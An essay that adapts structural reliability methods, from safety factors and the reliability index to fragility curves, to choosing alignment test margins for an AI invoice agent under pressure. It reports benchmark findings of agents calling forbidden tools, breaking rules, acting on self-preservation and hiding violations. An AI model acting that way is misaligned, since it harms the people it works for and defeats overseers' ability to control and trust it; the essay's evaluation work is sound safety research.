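# Can structural reliability methods set safety margins for AI alignment under pressure?

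## How do engineers turn variability into a safety margin?

Structural reliability is the branch of engineering concerned with how strong a structure, such as a bridge or a beam, has to be when nobody can know its future loads or exact strength. Engineers describe loads and strengths with probability distributions, choose an acceptable chance of failure, and calculate the margin between typical load and typical strength that keeps the chance that low. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims and keep to the limits that their developers and users intend. People who test AI systems for alignment also have to choose a margin, and the engineers' calculation is one possible way to choose it.

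Suppose a company plans to let an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools and little supervision, handle its supplier invoices. The agent may not approve a payment above a set limit without a manager's signature, and it may not edit the log of its own actions. In several weeks of trial on ordinary invoices, it breaks neither rule, but ordinary invoices offer little reason to break them. At the end of a quarter, the manager may be on a plane, a supplier may threaten to stop deliveries within the hour, and the agent's instructions may include a remark that the company will replace it if the backlog remains. Pressure means the features of a situation (deadlines, threats, incentives, conflicts between goals) that make misconduct more attractive to an AI system.

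The team can test the agent under more pressure than it will usually meet, but it is hard to decide how much more. Suppose the team has a single scale for pressure, on which a typical working session scores 10, and the agent keeps its rules in every test up to 20. Its alignment margin, the ratio of the highest pressure it has withstood in tests to the pressure of ordinary use, is then two. One colleague thinks two is plenty for a program that reads invoices, and another wants five. Neither can connect the preferred number to a chance of misconduct, so they have no way to settle the argument. Structural engineers were in much the same position until the 1960s.

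### One factor for everything

Engineers call the demand on a structure its load, S, and the load at which it fails its strength or resistance, R. In *Load and Resistance Factor Design*, a 1981 account of new American rules for steel, Galambos, one of their main developers, prefers to define strength as the force at which a structure reaches a clearly stated limit state, meaning the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable performance. He avoids the word "failure" because it suggests collapse, and much of what engineers want to prevent is far less severe. The National Bureau of Standards, the American federal laboratory that published an influential study of building loads in 1980, sorts limit states into two groups. Ultimate limit states involve the collapse of part or all of a structure. Serviceability limit states involve loss of use, such as a floor that shakes or a wall that cracks,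 and designers can tolerate them more often because they endanger fewer people. The structure's purpose determines which kind controls the design. A water tank must not leak, for example, so its designer may well start by preventing leaks and then check that the walls are strong enough.

Engineers traditionally keep S below R with a single number, the factor of safety. Missouri S&T's *Allowable Stresses and Loads*, a teaching page, defines it as actual strength divided by required strength and gives 1 to 10 as the usual range. (Aircraft engineers often subtract one and call the result the margin of safety, so a factor of 2 is a margin of 100 percent.) Under the structural codes in force until the 1960s, a designer computed the stresses that the expected loads would cause and checked that they stayed below a fixed fraction of the yield stress, at which the material begins to deform permanently.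 Bruce Ellingwood, who led the 1980 study, gives the example of a limit of 60 percent of the yield stress, or a safety factor of 5/3, in *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a retrospective from NIST, as the bureau is now called. He writes that nobody knew the risk of failure of such a structure, and that the 5/3 was a value judgment the standard's writers drew from experience.

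Experience did change these numbers. Teichgräber (2024), in *On the edge of structural code development*, traces the British factor for reinforcing steel, which was 2.0 early in the twentieth century. In 1939, with steel running short, the British Standards Institution cut it to 1.6 for bending and 1.8 for lengthwise tension. After the war, engineers judged the lower values reasonable and settled on 1.7 for both. The wartime cuts were in effect an unplanned test of lower factors. Ellingwood thinks this kind of learning works well while a technology is stable or changes slowly, but fails when construction practice changes faster than engineers' knowledge.

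A single safety factor has a second weakness, which more experience does not fix. The bureau's study compares two concrete roofs designed for the same snow with the same allowable stresses. One is a heavy beam and slab structure, and the other is a light folded plate. A large part of the heavy roof's load is its own weight, which designers can estimate closely. More of the light roof's load is snow, which varies a great deal, so the light roof is more likely to fail even though both have the same safety factor.

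The discrepancy can be much greater where one load counteracts another. In another of the bureau's examples, the weight of a structure compresses a section near its base by 400 pounds per square inch, while the design wind pulls the same section apart by 500. The net tension is 100 and the material can take 200, so the safety factor is two. If the wind load rises by 20 percent, the pull becomes 600 and the net tension 200, which uses up the entire margin. The bureau notes that investigators have attributed the failure of the cooling towers at Ferrybridge in England to this cause.

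### From scatter to a chance of failure

To do better, an engineer has to quantify how much each quantity varies. The usual measure is the coefficient of variation, V, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the bureau's study, V is 0.10 for dead load (the weight of the structure and anything permanently attached to it), 0.25 for the largest live load (people, furniture, stored goods) that a floor carries in 50 years, and 0.37 for the largest wind load in the same period. For structural steel members, V is mostly between 0.11 and 0.15.

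Each of these figures rests on a good deal of testing and some judgment. For a steel beam, the bureau multiplies three ratios. The first is the strength of beams in the laboratory divided by the strength that theory predicts (mean 1.02, V 0.06). The second is the real yield stress divided by the specified one (1.05 and 0.10), and the third is the real dimensions divided by those in the handbook (1.00 and 0.05). The product of the means gives an average strength 1.07 times the nominal one. The combined coefficient of variation is the square root of the sum of the squares, about 0.13. For beams over several supports, Galambos draws the first ratio from 41 tests, and he describes the resulting values as the best that a number of experienced people could come up with.

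Once S and R have distributions, the chance of failure follows from one integral:

$$P_f=\int_0^{\infty}F_R(s)\,f_S(s)\,ds$$

Here $f_S(s)$ is the probability density of the load, so $f_S(s)\,ds$ is the chance that the load falls in a narrow band around s. $F_R(s)$ is the distribution function of strength, the chance that the structure's strength is no greater than s. Multiplying these two chances gives the chance that the load is near s and the structure is too weak to carry it, and the integral adds up these products over all loads. The formula assumes that load and strength are independent, so weak structures are no more likely than strong ones to face heavy loads.

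An invented example with three loads shows what the integral does. The load is 10 on 90 percent of occasions, 20 on 9 percent and 30 on 1 percent. Among the structures, 0.01 percent cannot carry 10, 1 percent cannot carry 20 and 20 percent cannot carry 30. The chance of failure is 0.90 × 0.0001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.20, or about 0.003. Two-thirds of that total comes from the load of 30, even though it is the rarest. The ordinary load of 10 contributes only 3 percent, so an engineer who watched only ordinary loads would learn very little about the risk of failure.

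A chance of failure also needs a period, without which practically every statement about a structure's reliability is meaningless (Vrouwenvelder 2014, *Reliability based structural design*). The international standard ISO 2394, quoted in *Aspects of Structural Safety* (Köhler 2021), defines structural safety as the ability to avoid exceeding ultimate limit states with a specified reliability over a specified time. The bureau's study uses a 50-year period, and the S in its calculations is the largest load in that time. This is much larger than the everyday load. At an arbitrary moment, the live load on a floor averages about a quarter of the basic figure in the code.

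For two families of distributions the integral reduces to a short formula. If R and S are both normal, with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, the difference R − S is normal too, and failure means that the difference is below zero. The reliability index, written β, counts how many standard deviations lie between the average difference and zero:

$$\beta=\frac{\mu_R-\mu_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_S^2}},\qquad P_f=\Phi(-\beta)$$

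where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Loads and strengths are rarely negative, though, and engineers think about them in ratios, so they often assume lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normal. Failure then means that the logarithm of R/S is below zero. Duke University's *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026), a set of course notes, defines the index for this case in terms of the means and standard deviations of the logarithms, which comes to

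$$\beta=\frac{\ln(\tilde R/\tilde S)}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\ln R}^2+\sigma_{\ln S}^2}},\qquad \sigma_{\ln}^2=\ln(1+V^2)$$

The tildes mark medians, the values that R and S each exceed half the time. The relation between β and the probability of failure is the same as before.

| Reliability index β | Probability of failure | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 6 |
| 2.0 | 0.023 | 44 |
| 2.5 | 0.0062 | 160 |
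| 3.0 | 0.00135 | 740 |
| 3.5 | 0.00023 | 4,300 |
| 3.8 | 0.000072 | 14,000 |
| 4.0 | 0.000032 | 32,000 |
| 5.0 | 0.00000029 | 3.5 million |

For values of β between 1 and 4, Vrouwenvelder gives $10^{-\beta}$ as a first approximation of the failure probability, so raising β by one makes failure very roughly ten times less likely.

The lognormal formula quantifies the problem with the two roofs. Suppose two structures have the same strength, with V of 0.15, and the same safety factor of two, meaning that median strength is twice median load. If the load on one varies like dead load, with V of 0.10, β is 3.9 and the chance of failure is about 1 in 18,000. If the load on the other varies like live load, with V of 0.25, β is 2.4 and the chance of failure is about 1 in 125, more than a hundred times higher.

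Real codes contained discrepancies as large as this. Galambos designs a steel floor beam with two 28-foot spans using two parts of the 1978 American specification, either of which an engineer could lawfully follow. The older allowable-stress rules give a beam weighing 62 pounds per foot, with a mean strength 2.6 times the mean load and a β of 5.6. The newer rules, which are based on the load at which the whole beam gives way, give a beam weighing 50 pounds per foot, with a ratio of 1.8 and a β of 3.5. If the lognormal formula is accurate, the chance of failure is about 1 in 100 million under the older rules and about 1 in 4,300 under the newer ones.

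Engineers seldom know the far ends of these distributions. When they know only the means and the scatter, the bureau calls the probability from the formula "notional", meaning that it is useful for comparing designs but does not predict how many beams will fail. A beam with a β of 5.6 is safer than one with a β of 3.5, but no set of beam tests could establish whether its chance of failure is really 1 in 100 million.

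### A worked example

The formula can also be solved for the margin that achieves a chosen β. In this example, strength has a V of 0.15, the bureau's figure for a steel beam-column (a member that bends while carrying a vertical load), and load has a V of 0.25, its figure for the largest live load in 50 years. Both are assumed to be lognormal, and β is set at 3, the value the bureau used for floors.

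The standard deviations of the logarithms come first. For strength it is the square root of ln(1 + 0.15²), or 0.149, and for load the square root of ln(1 + 0.25²), or 0.246. Together they make √(0.149² + 0.246²) = 0.288. The logarithm of the required ratio is three times that, 0.864, and so

$$\frac{\tilde R}{\tilde S}=e^{0.864}\approx 2.37$$

The median strength must be about 2.37 times the median load. The ratio of the means is slightly lower, at 2.33, because a lognormal mean lies above its median and the gap is larger for the load, which varies more. The bureau's version of the formula uses V in place of the standard deviation of the logarithm and gives 2.40. This approximation is fair when V is below about 0.30.

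To apply the same arithmetic to the invoice agent, suppose the pressure of its sessions varies like the floor loads and the pressure at which it first breaks a rule varies like the strength of the steel, although nobody has any reason yet to believe this. On a scale where a typical session scores 10, the agent's typical breaking point would then have to be 23.7. About one session in 740 would still end in a broken rule, which in a busy accounts department might happen every week.

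A safety factor of 2.37 works only for this pairing of load and strength. It is more useful to divide it into one part for the load and another for the strength, which engineers do using the design point.

A graph can show the logarithm of the load on one axis and the logarithm of the strength on the other, each measured in standard deviations from its median. The origin represents a median load on a median structure. Load equals strength along a straight line some distance from the origin, and the structure fails beyond that line. The shortest distance from the origin to the line is β, which is 3 here, and the closest point on the line is called the design point. The most likely failures are near the design point, because every other point on the line is farther from the origin.

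How far the path runs in each direction depends on which quantity scatters more. The load's share of the distance is 0.246/0.288 = 0.855 and the strength's is 0.149/0.288 = 0.518 (the squares of the two shares add to one). Vrouwenvelder gives the value of a normal variable at this point as its mean times 1 − αβV, where α is the share, positive for strengths and negative for loads. Applied to logarithms, the same rule gives

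$$\frac{S^*}{\tilde S}=e^{0.855\times3\times0.246}\approx1.88,\qquad \frac{R^*}{\tilde R}=e^{-0.518\times3\times0.149}\approx0.79$$

where the asterisks mark values at the design point. The typical failure in this example is thus a load 1.88 times the median meeting a strength 0.79 times the median. Neither is extraordinary taken alone. About one load in 190 is that heavy, and about one structure in 17 is that weak. Dividing 1.88 by 0.79 gives back the 2.37, apart from rounding. On a logarithmic scale nearly three-quarters of the margin belongs to the load, because the load is the less predictable of the two.

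A designer can now use two numbers instead of the graph. The designer multiplies the median load by 1.88 and the median strength by 0.79, and requires the second product to be at least as large as the first. With a median load of 100, the factored load is 188 and the median strength must be at least about 237.

That is the form of load and resistance factor design, LRFD for short. The general rule is

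$$\phi R_n \ge \gamma_1 S_{n,1}+\gamma_2 S_{n,2}+\dots$$

in which $R_n$ and $S_n$ are the nominal strength and loads that the code prescribes, φ is a resistance factor below one, and each γ is a load factor, usually above one. For a floor under dead and live load, the American rules of the early 1980s multiply the dead load by 1.2 and the live load by 1.6. The gap between the two reflects the difference in their scatter. On the other side of the inequality, Galambos reports a draft factor of 0.85 for steel beams and 0.75 for columns, because the theory of beams predicts their strength more accurately than the theory of columns does. The heavy and the light roof no longer share a factor: the roof that carries more snow in proportion to its own weight ends up with the larger overall margin.

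These published factors necessarily differ from the 1.88 and 0.79 in the example, for two reasons. First, a code multiplies nominal values, which need not be medians. The average steel beam is 7 percent stronger than its nominal strength, and the average dead load is 5 percent heavier than its nominal weight. Second, floors carry dead and live load together, in proportions that vary between buildings. In the bureau's calculations, the ideal factor for live load rises as live load makes up more of the total. A committee that wants a single factor for every floor therefore has to accept that some floors will be slightly above or below the target.

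The load factors hardly changed when the bureau switched its calculations from one material's strength statistics to another's, such as from steel to concrete. This allowed one committee to set the load factors for all materials, and the steel, concrete and timber committees to choose their own resistance factors afterwards. Engineers take both sets of factors from the code, so they never have to work with probabilities.

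### How the factors got their values

Galambos traces probabilistic design to wartime experience with aircraft, which suggested that engineers could quantify the uncertainties in a design, and to a series of papers by Alfred Freudenthal in the 1950s. Freudenthal (1961), in *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, defined the safety factor through the distribution of the ratio of resistance to load and derived the probability of failure from it. The use of several safety factors instead of one arose separately. Alfred Pugsley proposed it in England, the Soviet Union wrote a specification around it, and the American Concrete Institute adopted it, all with values that engineers had picked by intuition. By about 1960, codes did not yet use the probabilistic theory to set their factors.

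A simplification brought them together. Hardly anyone knew the full distributions that Freudenthal's method required, but engineers could obtain means and standard deviations, which are all the reliability index requires. C. Allin Cornell published a proposal for a probability-based structural code in 1969. The early form of the index had a defect, which the bureau demonstrates on a steel beam. An engineer can say that the beam fails when its bending strength falls below the bending moment on it, or when its yield stress falls below the stress in it. Both statements describe the same event, yet the early formula gives a β of 3.97 for one and 4.28 for the other. In 1974 Hasofer and Lind corrected this by measuring the distance to the failure boundary itself, as in the graph with the design point. For the bureau's beam, the corrected calculation gives 5.14 whichever way the engineer writes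 the condition. Part of the increase comes from treating the yield stress as lognormal.

In the summer of 1979 Ellingwood brought Galambos, Cornell and the concrete specialist James MacGregor to the bureau to develop load factors for all common building materials. Each material's committee had been moving towards its own probabilistic rules, and an engineer who put a steel frame on concrete walls might soon have faced two incompatible sets of loads. The four published their study in June 1980. The national load standard adopted their factors in its 1982 edition and, according to NIST, kept them essentially unchanged for the rest of the century. Similar methods spread to Canada, Australia, Japan and elsewhere. The Eurocodes use the same construction, called partial factors, but divide the strength by a number above one where the American rules multiply it by a number below one. The example's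 0.79 would become a divisor of about 1.26. The standard Eurocode target is a β of 3.8 over 50 years, and *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) reports that engineers are still discussing the target levels for the next generation of these codes.

The American β of 3 came from the buildings that engineers were already designing, not from theory or from a number of collapses that the public might accept. Ellingwood's group took a wide range of beams, columns, walls and connections that followed the codes of 1979 and computed the β that each design implied. The results varied widely. Typical floor beams under dead and live load had a β of 2.8 in reinforced concrete and 2.5 in steel. A concrete beam with minimum reinforcement against shear had 2.0. A brick wall had 7.4 if someone had inspected its construction and 4.7 if no one had.

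Many common members had a β between 2.5 and 3, and the profession broadly agreed that they performed satisfactorily, so the group set a target β of 3.0 for dead load with live load or snow. In a second round of calculation, it searched for the load factors that would come closest to this target across the usual proportions of dead and live load. Engineers call this procedure calibration. In the bureau's words, the new criterion should yield designs "essentially the same, in an overall sense" as accepted practice. Safety should vary less from one design to another, because designs that had been much safer than the rest can lose some material and those that had been less safe gain some. Galambos, describing the same work, insists that judgment and experience play a crucial part and that the probabilistic methods are tools for the people who decide.

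Calibration therefore depends on having many existing structures that people have used long enough to call satisfactory. It carries the safety of those structures over into new ones, including any safety that the calculation leaves out. That omitted safety may have been large for wind and earthquakes. Beams designed for these loads under the old codes had noticeably lower indices, near 2 where wind dominated and about 1.5 for a steel beam in Los Angeles under earthquake load. Taken literally, those figures meant that buildings needed to be much stronger, but existing buildings did not seem to be suffering from the apparent shortfall. The group also noted that the model might understate their strength, because walls and cladding carry part of the wind load and members that share a load are seldom all weak together. It set the targets at 2.5 for wind and 1.75 for earthquakes, close to what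 existing practice delivered, and left others to debate what the profession should do next. The group wrote that the profession could show that its simple wind and earthquake calculations understate the real safety, show that designs for floor and snow loads are safer than they need to be, explain why less safety is appropriate against wind and earthquakes, or raise the factors for those two loads.

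## What would load, strength and failure mean for an AI system?

The engineers at the bureau could measure both load and strength in pounds, even if they had doubts about wind and earthquakes. An AI agent has no such ready-made quantities, so each term needs a definition before anyone can quantify it.

The natural choice for the load S is the pressure in one session, drawn at random from all the sessions in which people will use the agent. Pressure usually changes during a session, so S should be the highest level it reaches, just as the bureau took the largest floor load in 50 years. The limit state is then a particular forbidden act, and the strength R is the pressure at which the agent first commits it.

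| Term | Floor beam | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Load, S | Largest load in 50 years | Highest pressure in one session |
| Strength, R | Load at which the beam gives way | Pressure at which the agent first breaks a given rule |
| Limit state | Bending moment equals bending strength | An unsigned payment above the limit goes out |
| Scatter in S | Furniture, people, stored goods | Deadlines, threats and incentives that differ between sessions |
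| Scatter in R | Steel quality, dimensions, errors in theory | Context, random sampling, model version |

The table overstates the match, because snow falls on a roof however the roof behaves, while an agent partly creates its own load. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes the pressure a tester writes into a prompt from the pressure that builds up during a task as the permitted actions become slower, more costly or impossible. Two agents running on the same model can face different pressure, depending on what has already happened and what resources remain. An invoice agent that works slowly, for example, leaves itself less time before its deadline. A company that replaces its agent may therefore change the load as well as the strength, so the pressure it recorded with the old agent may not apply to the new one.

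The failure integral also assumes that load and strength are independent, which is doubtful here. When the manager is on a plane, the supplier's threat weighs more, which raises the load, and the agent cannot ask the manager, which lowers its strength. In the worked example with floor loads and steel, a correlation of −0.5 between the logarithms of load and strength would reduce β from 3 to 2.5 and raise the failure rate from about one in 740 sessions to one in 160. Testers can avoid this error by measuring strength in the kinds of situation where high pressure occurs.

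### Naming the act

"The agent is misaligned" cannot serve as a limit state because people reading the same transcript may disagree about whether it is true. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) split alignment into 37 behaviours and wrote 904 scenarios, each with its own pass and fail criteria. In one scenario, a user with a flawed business plan claims experience at a startup accelerator, and the model fails if it drops its criticism because of the claim.

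Even criteria this specific leave room for dispute. Petrova and Burden had five people rate each of 50 transcripts on a five-point scale and compared the ratings with those of an AI judge. The scores agreed well (a correlation of 0.84), but the people and the judge seldom pointed to the same fail criteria (an overlap of 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement). The human raters also agreed much more closely on clear failures (a standard deviation of 0.33 points) than on borderline cases (1.01). This complicates a reliability calculation, because a limit state is a boundary and the raters disagreed most about cases near it.

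Still, some evidence supports treating alignment as a single property. Petrova and Burden found that models that scored high on one behaviour tended to score high on the others, with self-preservation as the notable exception. This helps a buyer rank models, but it doesn't show at what pressure a particular model will send an unsigned payment.

Failure is easier to work with when it is defined as a specific act. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tests models under rising pressure by giving each agent two tools that could complete its task and forbidding one of them. A run counts as a failure when the agent calls the forbidden tool, which software can record without a judge.

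The measured failure rate still depends heavily on which act counts as failure. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count a run as misaligned only if the agent ends it with a specified harmful action. If the agent takes a harmful preparatory step and stops there, they record a "failed attempt", which they exclude from the misalignment rate. A bank might well want to count it. *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between goals and imperfect rules, lets a model follow the rule, break it or refer the decision to someone else. GPT-5 referred 31 percent of decisions without pressure and 54 to 72 percent under pressure, depending on the kind. This increase would look like a sharp rise in failures if the limit state were "stops following the rule", but it would be what the company hoped for if the limit state were "breaks the rule on its own authority".

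The invoice agent needs at least two limit states, one for the unsigned payment and one for the edited log. The agent's strength may differ between them, and the company may tolerate one failure much less than the other. Other industries already make this distinction. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites the process industry, whose standards tie the target probability of a dangerous failure to its consequences.

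### The fragility curve

A tester can load a beam until it breaks and record the force. An agent has no such breaking point, because its language model picks each piece of output at random from a weighted list of options. The agent may therefore keep a rule in one run and break it in the next, given the same input.

Earthquake engineers face a similar problem for a different reason. They usually describe ground shaking by one number, such as peak acceleration, but two earthquakes with the same peak can damage the same building differently. Iooss and Le Gratiet (2017), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis of functional risk curves based on Gaussian processes*, explain that damage is therefore random at every value of the peak. The fragility curve gives the probability of damage at each value. Engineers introduced these curves in the 1980s for nuclear plants, according to *Reference prior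 for Bayesian estimation of seismic fragility curves* (2023), partly because they could estimate them from small samples that recorded only whether a structure had failed. Tests of AI agents often produce the same kind of data.

The usual curve has a lognormal shape:

$$F_R(s)=P(\text{failure}\mid S=s)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(s/m)}{\zeta}\right)$$

Here m is the load at which half the structures fail, and ζ measures how gradually the curve rises around that load. Iooss and Le Gratiet note that the curve can also be read as the distribution of the greatest load a structure can bear without damage. This is the strength distribution in the failure integral, so the rest of the engineers' calculation can stay the same. A team would run its agent many times at each of several pressures, in varied situations, and record the share of runs that end in the named act. The integral then weights these shares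 by how often real sessions reach each pressure.

The lognormal shape is an assumption even for buildings, and *Seismic fragility curves for structures using non-parametric representations* (2017) estimates fragility curves without it. A lognormal curve starts at zero probability of failure and rises toward one, and for agents it can be wrong at both ends. In the tests by Sehwag and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 called the forbidden tool in 2.2 percent of tasks with no added pressure, and in only 10.5 percent after every level of pressure had been applied. Some of its failures therefore have nothing to do with pressure, and in nearly nine tasks out of ten its strength, if it has one, lies beyond the range of the test.

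Load can also be measured on more than one scale. *Seismic reliability assessment of classical columns subjected to near-fault ground motions* (2013) describes an earthquake by its magnitude and its distance, which turns the fragility curve into a surface. A team could do the same with the tightness of a deadline and the severity of a threat. If it combines them into one score, sessions with the same score will still differ, and those differences will add to the scatter. The calculation remains sound as long as the mix of sessions at each score is about the same in testing as in real use.

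### When more pressure brings less misconduct

A bridge that can carry 30 tons can also carry 20. Engineers assume this when they talk about strength, so a fragility curve, which plots the probability of failure against load, never falls as load increases. The evidence is mixed on whether AI agents that withstand strong pressure also withstand weaker pressure.

In *MemeEconomy* (2026), all ten models misbehaved more under a "desperation" framing than under normal conditions, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. But comparing two conditions cannot show what happens between or beyond them. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found no detectable link between an agent's falling revenue and its misaligned messages. The estimated odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95 percent interval from 0.28 to 2.45, so the data would also fit a doubling of the odds.

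Two other results point the opposite way. People in the *GAIN* tests broke rules nearly twice as often when they stood to gain personally (20.1 percent of decisions, against 10.9 percent without pressure). GPT-5 and two other OpenAI models almost never did so under that incentive, and Gemma 3 and Qwen-3 broke rules less often than they had without pressure. When Wang and colleagues varied the severity of the consequences in their scenarios, the misalignment rate was 88.2 percent with only minor fines at stake and 70.3 percent with lives or major losses at stake. High stakes give an agent reason both to finish the job and to be careful, so they may not belong on the same scale as deadlines.

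The cumulative curves in *PropensityBench* cannot show whether an agent that fails at one level of pressure would also fail at higher levels. Each run ends at the first forbidden call, so the running total of failures cannot decrease as pressure rises.

Suppose that pressure is 10 in 90 percent of sessions, 20 in 9 percent and 30 in 1 percent, and that an agent breaks its rule in 0.1, 2 and 0.5 percent of sessions at those three levels. Its overall failure rate is 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.005, or about 1 in 360. This calculation works even though the failure rate rises and then falls as pressure increases, but the agent has no strength in the engineers' sense. A team that tested it only at 30 would see about one failure in 200 runs and might assume that it did better at 20, where it fails once in 50. The team could truthfully report that the agent withstood three times the ordinary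 pressure, but that result would be a poor guide to its behavior at lower pressures, so the team would have to test the whole range.

Ranking the test conditions by how often they produce failures would guarantee a rising curve, and the ranking would apply only to the model tested. Sehwag and colleagues found that different families of models were sensitive to different kinds of pressure. Nobody could place a new situation in the ranking without first testing the model in that situation.

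### Why a factor of two has no fixed meaning

Even when misconduct rises steadily with pressure, the size of the margin depends on how the pressure scale is numbered. The agent whose typical session scores 10 and which keeps its rules up to 20 has a margin of 2. Squaring every score changes those figures to 100 and 400 and raises the margin to 4, although the agent and its sessions have not changed.

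Squaring both load and strength does not change the failure probability, because a load exceeds a strength whenever the square of the load exceeds the square of the strength. Squaring doubles every logarithm in the lognormal formula, so the numerator and denominator of β both double and β stays the same. In the worked example, the required ratio rises from 2.37 to 5.6, while β is still 3. Hasofer and Lind revised the reliability index because its value depended on how an engineer wrote the limit state. A ratio of pressures has much the same defect, because its value depends on the scale used to measure pressure.

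Engineers can say that one load is twice another because forces add up. A second identical sandbag doubles the load on a floor, whether the load is measured in pounds or newtons. Nothing comparable fixes the scale of pressure on an AI system. Sehwag and colleagues used a numbered scale of deadlines, from more than six months away at the lowest step to less than an hour away at the highest. Step 8 is more urgent than step 4, but not twice as urgent in any meaningful sense. A scale like this is called ordinal because it gives only the order, and any renumbering that keeps the order is as good as the original.

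Renumbering the levels can also change which model has the higher average. Suppose one model always fails at level 5, and another fails half the time at level 2 and half the time at level 7. The first has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. If the level numbers are squared, the second has the higher average, 26.5 against 25. *PropensityBench* reports the average level of failure as a model's "resilience", so some of its rankings could depend on how the levels are numbered.

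A statement about how often sessions exceed a given pressure does not have this problem. Engineers call the load exceeded on average once in a given number of years the return level, and we can count sessions instead of years. If one session in a million has a pressure above 40, squaring every pressure changes the threshold to 1,600 but leaves the frequency at one in a million. A margin on an ordinal scale should therefore be stated as a frequency, such as "tested to the pressure that one session in a million exceeds". It may not be possible to estimate that pressure for a real deployment.

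The return level needs a second number beside it, because an agent that passes a test may still fail occasionally at the same pressure. Let s* be the highest pressure in the tests. If misconduct never becomes rarer as pressure rises, then

$$P_f\le P(S>s^*)+F_R(s^*)$$

The first term of the bound counts every session above s* as a failure, and the second assumes that all other sessions fail as often as those at s*. Suppose one session in a million exceeds s*, and the agent fails once in 1,000 runs at s*. The bound is then about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the second term. The true rate may be far lower, since most sessions bring much less pressure than s*, but the team would need the rest of the fragility curve to show it.

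### Many copies, one set of weights

Beams vary from piece to piece, so the weakness of one beam is little evidence about the strength of the one beside it. Copies of a model are identical because they share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. One advantage of this is that a company can test exactly the model it will use, whereas the beam tested in a laboratory is never the one used in the building.

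Much of the scatter in an agent's strength comes instead from context. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names, but left their functions and the warnings about them unchanged, the failure rate of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent. Random sampling adds scatter within a single context, although it largely averages out over thousands of tasks. Across three repetitions of the whole test, the standard deviation of a model's overall failure rate was at most 1.3 percentage points. New versions are a third source, and an update can replace every copy of an agent at once. Without pressure, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash called the forbidden tool in 3.7 percent of tasks, compared with 36.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

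A fragility curve does not show which of these sources the failures come from. A failure rate of 20 percent may mean that every context produces a failure in one run out of five, or that one context in five produces a failure every time. In the first case, ten repetitions of a session have an 89 percent chance of including at least one failure. In the second, the chance stays at 20 percent however often the session is repeated, and testers learn nothing by running the same few scenarios again. Galambos could learn about the next beam from 41 earlier ones, but 41 runs in one context show only how much sampling matters in that context.

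AI systems that share weights also tend to fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates the effect of correlation with ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If an accident requires all ten to fail, its probability is 1 in 10 billion when the failures are independent and 10 percent when they are perfectly correlated.

The same reasoning applies to copies. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same invoice agent, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending an unsigned payment at the end of the quarter. On average, one copy will fail. If the failures are independent, the chance that more than ten copies fail is about 1 in 100 million. If they are perfectly correlated, there is a 99.9 percent chance that none fail and a 0.1 percent chance that all 1,000 do. Real deployments lie in between, because companies word their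 instructions differently and sampling varies between runs. But a large supplier that sends the same threatening message to all its customers would push many of them towards perfect correlation. An earthquake also loads many buildings at once, but their strengths vary. The reliability index of a single agent is the same whether or not failures are correlated, so someone responsible for all 1,000 would also need to know the correlation.

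### Gradual and sudden failure

Engineers call a failure ductile if the structure bends and stretches before it gives way, and brittle if it snaps. A sagging beam gives people time to leave. Broccardo and Royset argue in *Beyond the Design Point* that ductile and brittle failures are not equivalent even when they are equally likely, and that engineers lose information when they describe safety by probability alone.

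They propose a second index that also accounts for how far the load exceeds the strength when a structure fails. In their example, two structures have the same strength but face loads with differently shaped distributions, chosen so that both fail with a probability of about 1 in 4,100. The ordinary β is 3.49 for both. The new index is 3.19 for the structure whose load has the heavier tail (its extreme values become rare more slowly) and 3.21 for the other. The difference is small here, and the new index measures how severe a failure is, not how much warning comes before it. For an agent, severity might mean the size of the unsigned payment.

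Warning is harder to judge from the test results. An agent that splits a large invoice into two smaller ones before sending an unsigned payment gives its manager a chance to step in. Wang and colleagues separate runs in which the agent takes a harmful preparatory step from runs in which it goes straight to the final harmful act. When the scenario involved loyalty to a user, the agent took a preparatory step in 40 percent of runs and went straight to the final act in 35 percent. When the agent's own survival was at stake, direct violations were more common than preparatory steps. A preparatory step serves as a warning only if someone can see it, and some of the steps in these scenarios consisted of hiding the violation.

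The slope of a fragility curve is not a reliable measure of brittleness, or failure without visible warning. In *PropensityBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to its maximum failure rate by the fourth of twelve pressure levels, while GPT-4o's curve rose slowly and evenly. Yet more than 90 percent of GPT-4o's forbidden calls came immediately after a new pressure message, with no further attempt to use the permitted tool. A gradual curve can arise from many contexts that each have a sharp breaking point at a different pressure. Its slope also depends on how the pressure levels are numbered, which is arbitrary. A company that relies on its staff to intervene at the first sign of trouble therefore has to measure directly how often a visible sign comes before the forbidden act.

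## How much pressure will a deployed system meet?

To turn a fragility curve into a failure rate, a team also needs the load distribution. Engineers get theirs mostly by measuring loads over long periods. Weather stations record the wind for decades, gauges record river heights, and sensors in the road weigh the trucks that approach a bridge.

### Rare loads from a record

When studying floods, engineers often keep only the highest water level of each year. The highest of 50 annual peaks is a rough estimate of the 50-year return level, or 50-year flood. A 100-year flood has a 1 percent chance of occurring in any given year, so the chance of at least one is 26 percent over 30 years and 63 percent over a century.

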